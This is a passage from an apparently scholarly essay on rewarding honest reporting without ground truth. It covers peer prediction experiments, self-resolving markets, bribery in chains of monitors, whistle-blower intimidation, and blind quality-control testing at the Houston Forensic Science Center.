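Honest testing again requires a B of at least 18c, but always saying "yes" now earns nothing. The last row shows that laboratories can still earn nine times as much as honest ones without testing anything, if they agree to base their reports on some feature of the samples that costs nothing to observe, such as whether the serial number is even. To prevent this, the agency would have to give each laboratory different serial numbers and remove any other mark that both could see.

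This method might suit a drug laboratory that analyses thousands of similar bags of powder, if a second laboratory tests some of the same bags. It cannot be used for a single crime, because there is only one question to answer and the agency has no other cases from which to estimate how often the two investigators agree by chance.

### What people do in experiments

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, with about 2,000 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. In each round, a group of three or four players visited one of two equally likely kinds of house. One kind gave out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, and both otherwise gave out gummy bears. Each player secretly received one sweet and told a clown which kind it was. The clown could not check the reports and paid each player according to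 what the others said. Groups played 20 or 30 rounds. Players could not talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier reports.

| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay in the main uninformative equilibria | Games that ended in one of them | Games that ended in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement on M&M's pays most | $0.91 | $1.50 | about 46% | 5% |
| 2. Both kinds of agreement pay the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | at least 36% | under 4% |
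| 3. One player has to dissent | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players, $0.90 for the fourth | under 5% | none |
| 4. Unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

Hardly anyone played the honest equilibrium under any of these rules. Under the second, many groups settled on reporting gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and players said afterwards that they had done this deliberately. The third and fourth rules mostly prevented such coordination but did not make the players honest. In a fifth version, people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round, and two-thirds of them told the truth throughout.

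Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honest reporting takes no more effort than strategic reporting. Their results apply less to laboratories that have to pay for a test, because the players received their sweets free and so were more like witnesses than investigators. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable, and playing many rounds with the same partners gave players time to coordinate.

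Baillon and colleagues tested whether people would make an effort to get their information. Their method, *peer betting*, lets people who answer "yes" bet that the share of "yes" answers will be higher than expected beforehand, and people who answer "no" bet that it will be lower. In the alloy example, a laboratory that saw "yes" expects 5/9 of the others to say "yes" rather than half. It gains 1/18 of the stake on average, so the stake has to be at least 18c here too. If everyone gives the same answer, the organiser cancels all the bets.

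In the first experiment, participants could do a tedious task to obtain a signal or simply guess. Paying for accuracy, which was possible because the experimenters knew the truth, raised the share who did the task by about 23 percentage points compared with a flat fee. Peer betting raised it by nearly two-thirds as much. In the second experiment, a health survey during a pandemic, more people admitted breaking distancing guidelines under peer betting than for a flat fee. Nobody could check these admissions, but one would expect more of them if people had become more honest.

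The first experiment is more encouraging for mediated learning because it shows that payments based only on other people's reports can get people to work. It does not show that such payments would deter collusion. If 99 of 100 laboratories agreed to say "yes" and one to say "no", the bets would stand, and each of the 99 would win almost 9c without testing and could easily help compensate the loser.

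Other results are mixed. In a survey of psychologists, more respondents admitted to questionable research practices when the truth serum was used than in a comparison group. But they had not seen how the scoring worked, only heard that it came from a paper in *Science* and rewarded honesty, so the claim itself may have influenced them. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey of the field, found no convincing evidence in a 2020 trial that peer prediction helps with long-term forecasts. The forecasters recruited through Mechanical Turk did worse on average than random guessing in every group.

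### Markets that settle themselves

Simultaneous reporting wastes information, because nobody can build on what others have found. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a scheme in which people report in turn and a later, better-informed person's prediction stands in for the truth:

1. Each reporter sees all earlier predictions and announces her own probability of "yes".
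2. After each prediction, the market closes with a small probability α (alpha).
3. The last k reporters receive a flat fee.
4. Everyone else is scored on how much she improved the previous prediction, judged by the final one.

If a reporter moves the prediction from p to q and the final prediction is r, her score is

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

A laboratory that moves the prediction from 1/2 to 2/3 scores 0.22 if the market closes at 90 per cent, and loses 0.34 if it closes at 10 per cent. Someone who repeats the previous prediction scores zero.

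Because the market closes at random, no reporter knows whether she is the last. If the designer wants about 20 scored reporters and 6 paid a flat fee, she sets α at 1/26. Each reporter then has a 79 per cent chance of being scored, however many came before her.

The gap of k reporters is needed because people could otherwise mislead whoever judges them. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a reporter's evidence puts the probability of "yes" at either 49 or 99 per cent, and the next reporter knows almost nothing. If the first reporter's evidence points to 49 per cent but she says 99, the next reporter believes her and says about the same. Two confident predictions that agree score much better than two uncertain ones, so on the example's simple logarithmic score she gets −0.055 by lying and −0.693 by being honest. If many independent findings come between her report and the final prediction,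 they outweigh her lie, and the final prediction is close to what it would have been without it. For alloy tests that are right two-thirds of the time, six such findings are enough by their formula.

With a large enough gap, each reporter does strictly best by being honest if everyone else is honest. The required gap depends on how much the reporters' possible findings differ, which the designer may not know. If she doesn't, she can guarantee only an *approximate equilibrium*, in which nobody can gain more than some small amount by lying. People who don't care about the truth may still lie, since they have no reason to turn down even a small gain.

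The proof also assumes that reporters are rational, care only about their average payment, and started with the same beliefs, and that all of this is common knowledge. Their findings must be independent given the truth and neither too weak nor too strong. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that these markets cannot be truthful without shared initial beliefs. This is a serious limit for politically charged questions, on which people disagree from the start.

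More importantly for mediated learning, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that reporters already have their evidence, and leave the case where gathering it takes effort to future research. In the alloy example, a test improves a laboratory's expected score by 0.057 points when the prediction stands at 50 per cent, so a laboratory will test only if each point is worth at least about 18c. When the prediction stands at 98.5 per cent, a test adds only 0.0035 points, and each point must be worth about 286c. If the value of a point is fixed, laboratories will eventually stop testing, and the final reporter may be no better informed than the reporters she is supposed to judge.

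Random closing does not solve the problem of scarce evidence either. A market that concerns a limited number of blood samples may stay open after the last one is gone, but later reporters will have nothing new to add. Strulovici's model includes investigations that end at a random time, so Theorem 1 applies here as well.

### Can someone manipulate the market?

In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who pushes the price away from the truth loses money to others when the event settles the bets. According to *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025), theory predicts that manipulation can still have lasting effects on the price, though later trades will partly undo them. A self-resolving market has no event to settle the bets. The blog post *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets* (2024) argues that in a naive version, where the market price at some point determines the payments, manipulators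 could sometimes set the price wherever they liked because nobody would profit from correcting it.

The post describes random closing as an important improvement. If M of the N traders are manipulators, it estimates a chance of M/N that one of them makes the final prediction and so distorts the payments. This seems too optimistic, because honest reporters may believe earlier lies. Suppose the heat treatment does not work, ten honest laboratories test it, and five manipulators pretend to have seen "yes". If everyone believes all 15 reports, the final prediction will favour "yes" 70 per cent of the time, although only a third of the reporters are manipulators. Honest reporters who suspected manipulation would give earlier reports less weight, but they would then learn less from the genuine ones.

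The post also questions the assumption that there would be enough truthful traders. It finds this reasonable if there is some chance, perhaps very small, that the truth will eventually settle the bets, but shakier if the final prediction is certain to settle them, as it is by definition in mediated learning.

A related worry is that everyone might make the same prediction whatever they know. Srinivasan and colleagues reply that nobody would then improve on anyone else's prediction, so nobody would earn anything, whereas honest reporters earn something on average. But the first reporter is an exception, because she moves the market from its starting point. If she moves it from 50 to 99 per cent and everyone repeats her figure, she scores 0.64, about eleven times what an honest test would earn her on average. The others score nothing, but they also do no work. Srinivasan and colleagues call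 for experiments with their design, which would show whether people behave this way.

### Who collects the secret reports?

Strulovici considers simultaneous reporting, which he calls parallel monitoring, as a way around his theorems. His first concern is the central authority that collects the reports and makes the payments. A sport's governing body that wants to protect a star could secretly tell both laboratories to report a negative result. Their reports would match, so they would collect their bonuses and also please the governing body. Someone would have to monitor the authority and would report after it, so the sequential problem would return.

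Simultaneous testing also means the B sample can no longer be tested later as a safeguard. If both laboratories have already used their samples and announced a positive result, the athlete has no recourse.

Even an impartial authority would have to keep the investigators apart. That may be feasible for laboratories in different countries, but detectives at a crime scene question the same witnesses, who can tell one detective what the other seems to believe. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing at random which reports to compare, once all of them are in, and looking for suspicious patterns. Neither precaution helps much when there are only two investigators and one case. For some questions, simultaneous reporting is not realistic. Historians, for example, publish when they have finished and read one another's work.

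Paying for agreement can also fail when evidence is scarce, because two investigators may be unable to find the same thing. Suppose that if a suspect is guilty, exactly one of two detectives will find the murder weapon. The detective who finds it knows that the other has found nothing. If the authority pays for agreement, she does better to hide the weapon and report that she found nothing.

A scoring rule could in principle correct this. A detective who finds the weapon knows the other has nothing, while one who finds nothing puts the chance that the other has it at one in three. The authority can treat each detective's report as the corresponding forecast and score it against what the other detective reports. Under the quadratic rule, a detective who found the weapon gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. One who found nothing averages 5/9 for admitting it and 1/3 for inventing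 a discovery, because the other detective may produce the real weapon. But the authority can set these payments only if it knows how likely each detective was to find the weapon, and it has only one crime to judge from.

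## Who checks the checkers, and what if they take bribes?

Rewards for accurate reports are much less effective if the person a report would harm can pay to suppress it. Suppose a police officer discovers that a factory is dumping waste, for which the fine is $10,000. The owner would rather pay her $5,000 to say nothing, and she may prefer that too. Someone else could check the officer, but that person might also take a bribe.

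Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, suggested keeping such officers honest by paying them so well that they would hate to lose their jobs. An officer will refuse a $5,000 bribe that her superiors have a 10 per cent chance of discovering if dismissal would cost her more than $50,000. The state could also take a deposit from recruits and keep it if they turn out to be corrupt. But someone has to discover the bribe and want to report it. Becker and Stigler treat the chance of discovery as given, which, as Strulovici points out, assumes a reliable second level of monitoring.

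Another approach is to reward the officer for each offender she reports. If the reward is at least as large as the fine, no offender will offer her a larger bribe. But she can then earn just as much by reporting an innocent person. Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, conclude that the best reward has to balance the reduction in bribery against the increase in framing.

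Polinsky and Shavell's numerical example shows how both kinds of corruption weaken the law, even before the state pays any rewards. The fine is $10,000, and officers settle for a bribe of $7,000. Officers catch 11 per cent of offenders and can frame 3.3 per cent of innocent people, who also pay $7,000 to be left alone. Offenders therefore expect to pay $770 and innocent people $231, so breaking the law costs only $539 more than obeying it. With honest officers, the difference would be $1,100. They also find that the state should not punish this kind of extortion, because officers might respond by framing people instead of threatening to.

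### Guards in a circle

Preventing false accusations requires someone to check them, which brings back Juvenal's question of who guards the guards. In Hurwicz's circle, guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. Three guards are enough for every guard to be watched. Hurwicz says the circle succeeds if watching a guard makes that guard truthful, but that assumption is most of what he needed to prove.

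He did not analyse the circle formally, and Strulovici sees two problems with it. First, the guards' tasks never end, because guard 1 has to check how guard 3 checked guard 2's check of guard 1, and so on. Second, the three guards could easily collude to split the treasure, since each has some indirect control over the guard who watches her. In practice, institutions rarely let people monitor their own monitors, even indirectly.

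Hurwicz also believed that some guardians are honest. He called them "intervenors", people with the will and the power to stop corruption below them, and thought them "rare, but not non-existent". An intervenor would end the regress, as the honest second examiner did for the prosecutor. But he did not think enforcement always needed one. He described an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to theirs. Higher judicial officials set up a sting and prosecuted the culprits, which advanced the officials' own careers.

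The story shows that ambition can break up a corrupt hierarchy. But ambitious officials may be just as happy to convict innocent people, unless someone can tell the difference. A sting makes this easier because the officials stage the offence themselves and know what an honest employee would do. (David Rahman later proposed testing monitors with planted violations.)

*Peer discipline and incentives within groups* (Levine and Modica, 2016) describes a model in which self-interest keeps people checking one another. Members of a group first choose how to act, for example whether to contribute to a common cause. Each then audits a neighbour and punishes signs of bad behaviour. In the next round, members audit whether their neighbours carried out the previous audit, and can punish them if they did not. After each round there is some chance of another, so nobody knows that she is conducting the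 last audit.

Suppose being punished lowers a member's payoff by 100, doing an audit lowers it by 10, and skipping an audit raises the chance of a bad mark, and so of punishment, in the next round from 10 to 60 per cent. If there is another round, skipping lowers the member's payoff by 50 on average, so a 20 per cent chance of another round is enough to keep everyone auditing. A higher chance would leave the group worse off, because more rounds mean more audits and more punishment of diligent members, who still get bad marks 10 per cent of the time.

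This answers Juvenal only for checkers who might be lazy, because Levine and Modica's auditors choose whether to audit but cannot invent a bad mark or sell a good one. The group also enforces whatever suits its members. Levine and Modica mention unions and criminal gangs, and the same discipline could keep a corrupt police unit silent. A follow-up, *The whip and the Bible* (2021), adds members who feel guilty about neglecting their duty to the group.

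### A chain of checkers

Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, replaced the circle with an endless line of new people and allowed them both to lie and to take bribes. The chain works as follows:

1. A suspect commits a crime or does not.
2. The first checker investigates, at a cost c, or shirks. If the suspect is guilty, an investigation uncovers proof with probability λ.
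3. The checker accuses the suspect or announces that she found nothing. If she found nothing, the case closes.
4. If she makes an accusation, a second checker takes over. He investigates whether she had proof, and then accuses her of lying or closes the case. If he accuses her, a third checker investigates him, and so on.

An accusation is *wrongful* if the checker had no proof, even if the suspect is guilty. For each accusation, the accuser earns a reward, R, and the accused pays a fine. If the next checker then accuses the accuser, the accuser pays a fine, P. Evidence does not run out along the chain, because every accusation gives the next checker something new to investigate.

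A checker's best choice depends on three probabilities. Let γ (gamma) be the chance that the accusation she is checking was wrongful, β (beta) the chance that the next checker will investigate and report truthfully, and δ (delta) the chance that he will accuse her whatever he finds. She has four options:

| Option | What she does | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate truthfully | pays c and makes an accusation only if she has proof | λγ(R − δP) − c |
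| Accuse blindly | makes an accusation without looking | R − (λβ + δ)P |
| Accuse whatever she finds | pays c and makes an accusation either way | λγ(R − δP) + (1 − λγ)(R − (λβ + δ)P) − c |
| Close the case | says she found nothing | 0 |

Without bribes, such a chain can produce some honest investigations at constant rewards, though it is far from perfect. Suppose that λ is 0.5, the reward is 6c, the fine is 20c and half of all accusations are wrongful. Each checker investigates truthfully 40 per cent of the time, accuses blindly 10 per cent of the time and otherwise closes the case. All four options are then worth zero, so every checker is willing to behave this way. Blind accusations and proven ones are equally common, which keeps the share of wrongful accusations at one half.

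Bribery destroys this equilibrium. A checker who has proof that her predecessor lied can expect only 4c from revealing it, a 6c reward minus a 10 per cent risk of later being fined 20c over a false accusation. Her predecessor would pay up to 20c to avoid exposure, so both gain from any bribe between 4c and 20c. She takes the bribe and closes the case. Every checker with proof does the same, so only invented accusations become public.

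### Why the rewards have to grow

To make bribes pointless, the reward for exposing someone must be at least as large as the fine on that person plus the expected fine from a later false accusation. If the checkers are numbered and n is the current one, the condition is

R_n ≥ P_{n−1} + δP_n.

In the example, this means raising the reward from 6c to at least 22c. But at 22c a blind accusation is worth 16c on average, so everyone would make one. To deter blind accusations, the fine for a wrongful one has to rise from 20c to at least 73c. The next checker then needs a reward of more than 73c to turn down a bribe, which makes blind accusation attractive to him, and so on.

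Strulovici proves that no choice of rewards, fines and behaviour avoids this growth. His argument combines three requirements:

- To prevent bribes, the next reward must be at least as large as the current fine: R_{n+1} ≥ P_n.
- To deter blind accusations, the current reward must be no larger than the average fine they bring: R_n ≤ (λβ + δ)P_n.
- To make an investigation worth its cost, the next checker must be likely enough to expose a checker who skipped it. This requires β to be at least c/P_n, and therefore at least c/R̄, where R̄ is the highest reward that society can afford.

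The first two requirements together give R_n ≤ (λβ + δ)R_{n+1}. Since β and δ cannot add up to more than 1, the bracket is at most 1 − (1 − λ)β. By the third requirement, this is no more than 1 − (1 − λ)c/R̄. Each reward must therefore be at least G times the one before, where

G = 1/(1 − (1 − λ)c/R̄).

If λ is less than 1, G is greater than 1. With λ at 0.5 and a cap of 10c, G is 1/0.95, or about 1.053. Rewards that start at c and grow by this factor at each step pass the cap at the 45th step. Raising the cap to 100c delays this only until the 919th step. Once some checker cannot be made honest, the one before her has no reason to fear being caught, so she cannot be made honest either. The same argument applies to every earlier checker, back to the first. Strulovici answers "no one" to the question of who will guard the guardians.

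Few cases pass through 45 checkers, let alone 919, so this may look as remote as the last of a million documents in an archive. But G is a weak bound, sufficient for the proof, and the rewards actually have to grow much faster. In the first requirement Strulovici leaves out the expected fine for a later false accusation. If it stays in, the reward has to lie between two limits:

P_{n−1} + δP_n ≤ R_n ≤ (λβ + δ)P_n.

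The term δP_n appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves P_{n−1} ≤ λβP_n. When λ is 0.5, each fine must be at least twice the one before. This is because honest checkers and liars run the same risk of a false accusation. Their risks differ only when there is a real investigation, which exposes a liar at most half the time. A fine that starts at c reaches 16c after four steps, and the reward for exposing the person who faces it would have to exceed a cap of 10c. A cap of 100c lasts only seven steps.

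A chain with a known last checker does no better. He is in Laboratory B's position, so honesty breaks down first with him and then with each checker before him, even if nobody offers a bribe.

### Where the result may not apply

The theorem applies only if investigations miss some wrongdoing. If they always expose a liar (λ = 1), G equals 1 and rewards need not grow. The model also assumes that nobody checks a checker who closes a case. When Strulovici lets later checkers investigate them too, he proves the result only for λ below one half. Good enough detection might therefore make the chain of checks work, although he does not show that it would.

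Strulovici also assumes that everyone is risk-neutral and can trade punishments for money. The punishments need not be fines, but a guilty checker can always offer a bribe worth as much to her as avoiding the punishment. Real people have limited money, so an officer with $50,000 in savings cannot match a net reward of $60,000, however much she fears prison. If the punishment is prison and bribes have to be in cash, the rewards can stop growing once they exceed what a guilty officer could pay. This seems to be the most practical way around the theorem, though an officer may be able to offer favours as well as cash.

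Bribes in the model pass only between neighbours in the chain. This restriction makes the result stronger, since wider conspiracies would give checkers more ways to hide the truth. But the model also assumes that neighbours reach a deal whenever one would benefit both, while real checkers may fail to agree on a price or may not trust each other to keep quiet. Strulovici acknowledges that using two or more checkers at each level might make collusion harder, but they would then have to decide collectively what they had found.

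The theorem also covers only equilibria without collusion, in which checkers reveal what they discover. It leaves open whether a corrupt checker can be useful, but Mishra (2000) argues in *Hierarchies, Incentives and Collusion in a Model of Enforcement* that one can. Suppose an offender faces a fine of $10,000 and the officer who catches him gets $8,000 for reporting it. They will agree on a bribe of about $9,000. Now add a second officer who detects half of all bribes. The fine for taking a bribe is $10,000, but the second officer always accepts a $5,000 bribe instead of reporting it. The first officer then expects to lose $2,500 whenever she takes a bribe, so she will not accept less than $10,500. The offender would rather pay the $10,000 fine, so the first officer reports him.

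Officers with overlapping powers can have a similar effect. If a second officer has an even chance of catching the same offender and would also demand $9,000, the offender will pay the first officer no more than $5,500. The first officer does better to report the offender and collect $8,000.

In Mishra's model, officers can hide an offence but cannot invent one, so his result does not contradict Strulovici's. The corrupt supervisor also depends on corruption for his income. If the first officer becomes honest, the supervisor earns nothing by watching her, and if he stops watching, she can start taking bribes again. The same problem affects the officers when Mishra lets them choose how hard to work, because those who earn money only from catching offenders make no effort if there are no offences. Rewards for exposing wrongdoing can therefore reduce it but not eliminate it.

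### When complaining is dangerous

A corrupt official may not need to pay for silence if he can frighten people into it. He can threaten to block a colleague's promotion, for example, or to cut a village off from public services. A threat can also be much cheaper than a bribe, because if it works he never has to carry it out. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) studies how the authorities should respond to complaints when officials can make such threats.

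In their main example, an official gains 5 from corruption, and he loses 10 from an investigation if he is corrupt. A colleague knows whether he is corrupt. If he is, she gains 4 from an investigation that follows her complaint and 1 from an investigation without one. She loses 2 if the authorities investigate an honest official. The official can see whether an investigation takes place, but not whether she complained. He can threaten to harm her if he is investigated, but he loses 20 for each unit of harm he inflicts.

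Suppose the authorities investigate the official whenever his colleague complains, and never otherwise. An investigation then proves that she complained. He threatens to do her slightly more than 4 units of harm if he is investigated, so she keeps quiet. No investigation takes place, so he never has to carry out the threat, and he keeps the full 5 units.

Suppose the authorities investigate only half of the complaints, but also investigate 5.2 per cent of officials about whom nobody has complained. The official may then be investigated even if his colleague keeps quiet, and he would have to carry out his threat. To silence her he has to threaten about 4.3 units of harm, and he would lose 87 by inflicting it. He would lose another 10 from the investigation, so his expected loss is 5.2 per cent of 97, or about 5. If he makes no threat, she complains and he has a 50 per cent chance of losing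 10, so his expected loss is again 5. Either way he gains nothing from corruption, and a slightly higher rate of investigation would leave him worse off for being corrupt.

In this example, corrupt officials gain from threatening colleagues into silence when an investigation is more than about 9.7 times as likely after a complaint as without one. If the authorities investigated every complaint, they would also have to investigate 10.3 per cent of officials who had no complaint against them to deter these threats. If they ignored half of the complaints, that figure would halve. The reduction matters because, when the policy works, all the officials under investigation are honest.

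Protecting complaints is not quite the same as preventing corruption, however. The authorities could investigate every complaint and still make corruption unprofitable by also investigating 5.4 per cent of the officials who draw no complaint, because carrying out the threats would then use up the gains from corruption. Nearly all the deterrence here comes from investigating some officials at random, and ignoring some complaints adds little.

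Intimidation also makes complaint figures hard to interpret, because a department without complaints may have honest officials or people too frightened to report them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel cite early feedback on eBay, 99.1 per cent of which was positive, as a system that fear of retaliation had made almost useless. They recommend investigating enough people at random for complaints to start coming in, then raising the rates of investigation with and without a complaint in the same proportion. Because the ratio between the rates stays the same, an official who remains corrupt has no reason to change his threats, so any change in the number of complaints must come from officials who have stopped being corrupt. This holds even if some complaints are malicious.

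The colleague in this example cares about the truth, since she gains if the authorities investigate a corrupt official and loses if they investigate an honest one. The randomness protects a witness who already wants to speak, but it would not give a non-ethical witness a reason to be accurate. It also lets the authorities investigate an enemy and claim the choice was random. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest adding the randomness when people fill in the complaint survey, before the authorities see any answers. The authorities could then follow a fixed rule for every recorded complaint without knowing which ones were genuine.

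## Does testing reporters and changing their pay work in practice?

In a monitoring chain, the only evidence that a checker did her job is what the next checker reports. An employer can avoid this problem by arranging some of the cases herself, so that she already knows the right answer. *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (Rahman 2012) shows when such tests can keep a monitor honest, even if checking takes effort and nobody else sees what the monitor saw.

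An earlier version, Rahman (2010), begins with Ann, who owns a restaurant, and Bob, whose job is to count the till every night and tell her if it does not match the bills. If Ann pays him for reporting mismatches, he will report one every night without counting. If she pays him for reporting none, he will report none every night, also without counting. A flat wage gives him no reason to lie or to count. So on some nights Ann secretly takes money from the till. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on all other nights only if he reports none. Bob now has to count the money to know which report will earn his wage.

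### Paying for planted violations

Suppose an agency employs an inspector to look for hidden violations in factories, and each inspection costs her 1. The agency secretly plants a violation in 5 per cent of the factories, and there are no other violations. It pays her 20 for each planted violation she reports and fines her about 1.05 for each false report.

| What the inspector does | Average pay per factory | What remains after her costs |
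|---|---|---|
| Inspects and reports what she finds | 0.05 × 20 = 1 | 0 |
| Reports a violation everywhere without looking | 0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 1.05 = 0 | 0 |
| Never reports a violation | 0 | 0 |

The pay for inspecting only just covers its cost, so the agency has to pay slightly more to make inspecting the best choice. If the agency raises both the reward and the fine by a fifth, an honest inspector keeps 0.2 per factory, and guessing still earns nothing.

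If the agency plants violations in a share p of the factories and an inspection costs c, the reward has to be at least c/p, with a fine of c/(1 − p). Rarer tests therefore need larger rewards. If an inspection costs 1, the minimum reward is 100 when the agency plants violations in 1 per cent of factories, and 1,000 when it plants them in one factory in a thousand. Its average spending stays at 1 per factory because it pays the larger rewards less often. But an agency that cannot pay more than 100 for a single report has to plant violations in at least 1 per cent of factories.

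Rahman's own contract uses no fines. In his main example, a monitor called Robinson watches a worker called Friday. The owner usually tells Friday to work but occasionally, in secret, tells him to shirk. If the owner does this 5 per cent of the time, Robinson gets 20 for correctly reporting that Friday shirked and about 1.05 for correctly reporting that he worked. Robinson's incentives are the same as the inspector's, but he costs the owner 2 per check on average instead of 1. The extra cost may be worth paying, since employers often cannot collect fines. The owner also loses some output when Friday shirks, though Rahman points out that the owner could secretly ask Friday to do something harmless instead, such as change the colour of his socks.

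Rewarding the inspector becomes harder if some violations are genuine. Suppose that another 10 per cent of factories break the rules on their own. The agency cannot tell a genuine violation from a false report, so it fines her for reporting either. Inspecting now earns her only about 0.9 per factory, and the agency has to raise both payments by about 12 per cent to cover her costs. She will still report every violation she finds, because there is a one-in-three chance that the agency planted it, and the reward is much larger than the fine. But the tests are useful only if she cannot tell the planted violations from the genuine ones, because otherwise she would report only the planted ones.

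### When tests can end the regress

Rahman also examines when such contracts exist. He calls a departure from the desired behaviour *detectable* if the other people could act, even if only rarely, in a way that makes the departure change the probabilities of the reports. He proves (Theorem 4) that the owner can get as close as she likes to the behaviour she wants, whatever people's preferences, if and only if every departure from it is detectable.

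For example, Friday might be able to play solitaire in a way that Robinson cannot distinguish from work. Payment then cannot depend on which he is doing, so if Friday prefers solitaire, no contract will make him work. If Robinson can recognise solitaire whenever he looks, the owner can reward Friday for working.

The condition does not require detecting every shortcut Robinson might take as a monitor. The owner can use a test to discourage any shortcut it would reveal. If no test could reveal a shortcut, Robinson's reports must be as informative as if he had done the job properly, so they expose Friday just as often and the shortcut does no harm. This is how Rahman avoids an endless series of monitors.

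However, the theorem allows payments of any size. Rarer tests need larger rewards, so a cap on payments limits how close an owner can get to the behaviour she wants.

### Tip-offs and facts that nobody can stage

Rahman acknowledges that his contracts are vulnerable to collusion. Friday can tell Robinson what the owner asked him to do, and then neither has to make any effort. The owner can adjust the payments so that Friday has no reason to give this information away, but with only one worker she cannot stop Robinson from buying it. In the factory example, whoever plants the violations has a list of them. With that list, the inspector could earn the full rewards without inspecting anything, so she would pay up to 20 for each address on it.

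The agency might also cheat, because it saves 20 whenever it denies having planted a violation that the inspector found. Rahman rules this out by assuming that the owner's secret instructions are verifiable. A sealed record made in advance might make them so, but someone trustworthy would have to keep it. In a version with two workers, he has all payments pass between Robinson and the workers, so the owner neither gains nor loses by telling the truth. But an indifferent owner might still sell the list.

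Tests also require facts that somebody can stage. An anti-doping agency could mix the athlete's last blood sample with samples it had prepared, whose contents it knows, and send them all to Laboratory B under code numbers. Even though nobody could ever check the result for the athlete's sample, Laboratory B would have a reason to test it, because the laboratory could not tell it from the prepared ones. But nobody can stage a second fire in the German parliament to find out whether a historian is reliable. Even in routine work, some cases are too prominent to be tests, such as the murder of a well-known politician, which the detective would know her superiors had not arranged.

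Even so, planted cases are common. Rahman mentions that the US Transportation Security Administration adds images of bombs to the screens of airport baggage inspectors, and that employers on Mechanical Turk sometimes include pictures whose quality they already know. Police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near patrol officers to see whether the officers would hand them in. They have also set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would demand money for protection. Such tests can expose officers who take bribes as well as lazy ones, if the officers do not know who is running the operation.

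### Fake cases in a Houston laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center has published detailed results from its tests. It works mainly for the city's police but operates independently of them. It opened in 2014, after what *Science, evidence, law, and justice* calls "a notorious public failure of justice", and began to plant cases in September 2015. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, describe how the centre's quality division, which is separate from the sections it tests, does this:

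1. The staff invent a suspect with an online name generator, choose an address from a map and obtain a case number from the police records system.
2. They prepare evidence for which they know the answer. It may be blood with a known alcohol content, drugs that the police were about to destroy, or the fingerprints of colleagues whom the local database lists under false names.
3. They take most of the evidence to the police property room, where it receives a barcode like any other item.
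4. If the case needs a request for analysis, they submit one in the name of a police officer who has agreed to this. They then tell the officer about it, so that he does not give the test away if an analyst calls with a question.

By 2018 the centre aimed to plant cases equal to 5 per cent of each section's monthly work. Case managers deal with the police on the analysts' behalf, which *Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* describes as necessary for blind testing. An analyst who regularly discussed cases with detectives would probably soon notice the ones that no detective had heard of.

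By the end of 2018, the division had submitted 973 cases and the laboratory had completed 901 of them. In 40 of these, firearms examiners knew they were taking part in a check but could not see a colleague's conclusions. Analysts recognised 51 of the other 861 (about 6 per cent) as tests. They recognised 11 per cent of the seized drug cases, 3 per cent of the blood and urine cases, and none of the 16 forensic biology cases.

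Analysts recognised some tests from small details. The handwriting on some forms was too neat for a police officer, so the quality staff began to write more messily or with the wrong hand. A crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would normally hold it. One firearms examiner correctly identified a test because the gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined that gun. The true recognition rate may be higher than 6 per cent, because an analyst can notice a test and not report it. To discourage this, the centre gives analysts a Starbucks gift card for each test they identify and charges them $1 for each real case they mistake for a test.

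A recognition rate of 6 per cent would do little harm to a contract like the inspector's. If she could spot that share of the planted violations without inspecting, raising her reward from 20 to about 21.2 would make it worthwhile to inspect the remaining factories. If she could spot half of them, the reward would have to rise to 39. Some of the Houston analysts also recognised a test only after doing much of the work. For example, two analysts sitting near each other noticed that their drug samples had produced almost identical readings.

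### What no errors means

The centre judged all 901 results satisfactory. If the 861 unannounced cases were independent and typical of the laboratory's work, a true failure rate above about 0.35 per cent would be unlikely. Such a programme could have exposed the Massachusetts chemist who reported results without running all the tests, as long as some of the planted powders were not what they appeared to be. The correct answers need to vary so that an analyst cannot pass by always giving the same one. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of the 317 blood samples the Houston centre planted by July 2018 contained no alcohol.

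Work rated "satisfactory" could still contain mistakes. In one planted case, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box that asked for a fingerprint examination. In another, an analyst copied only some of the text messages on a phone. The centre changed its procedures after both cases. A fingerprint test could also count as satisfactory if the analyst found no prints, as long as she used the right techniques.

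The testers make mistakes too. In one case they believed they had submitted only cocaine, but the analyst reported cocaine and methamphetamine. The analyst was right, because the testers had contaminated the sample while preparing it. Under a contract that paid only for the expected answer, she would not have been paid for her accurate report.

Firearms examination shows how much depends on the scoring. Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on 51 planted cases up to June 2021, in which examiners compared bullets or cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. The examiners never matched items from different guns and never ruled out a match between items from the same gun. But they often gave no definite answer:

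| Truth | Comparisons | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 386 | 267 | 0 | 119 (31%) |
| Different guns | 143 | 37 | 0 | 106 (74%) |

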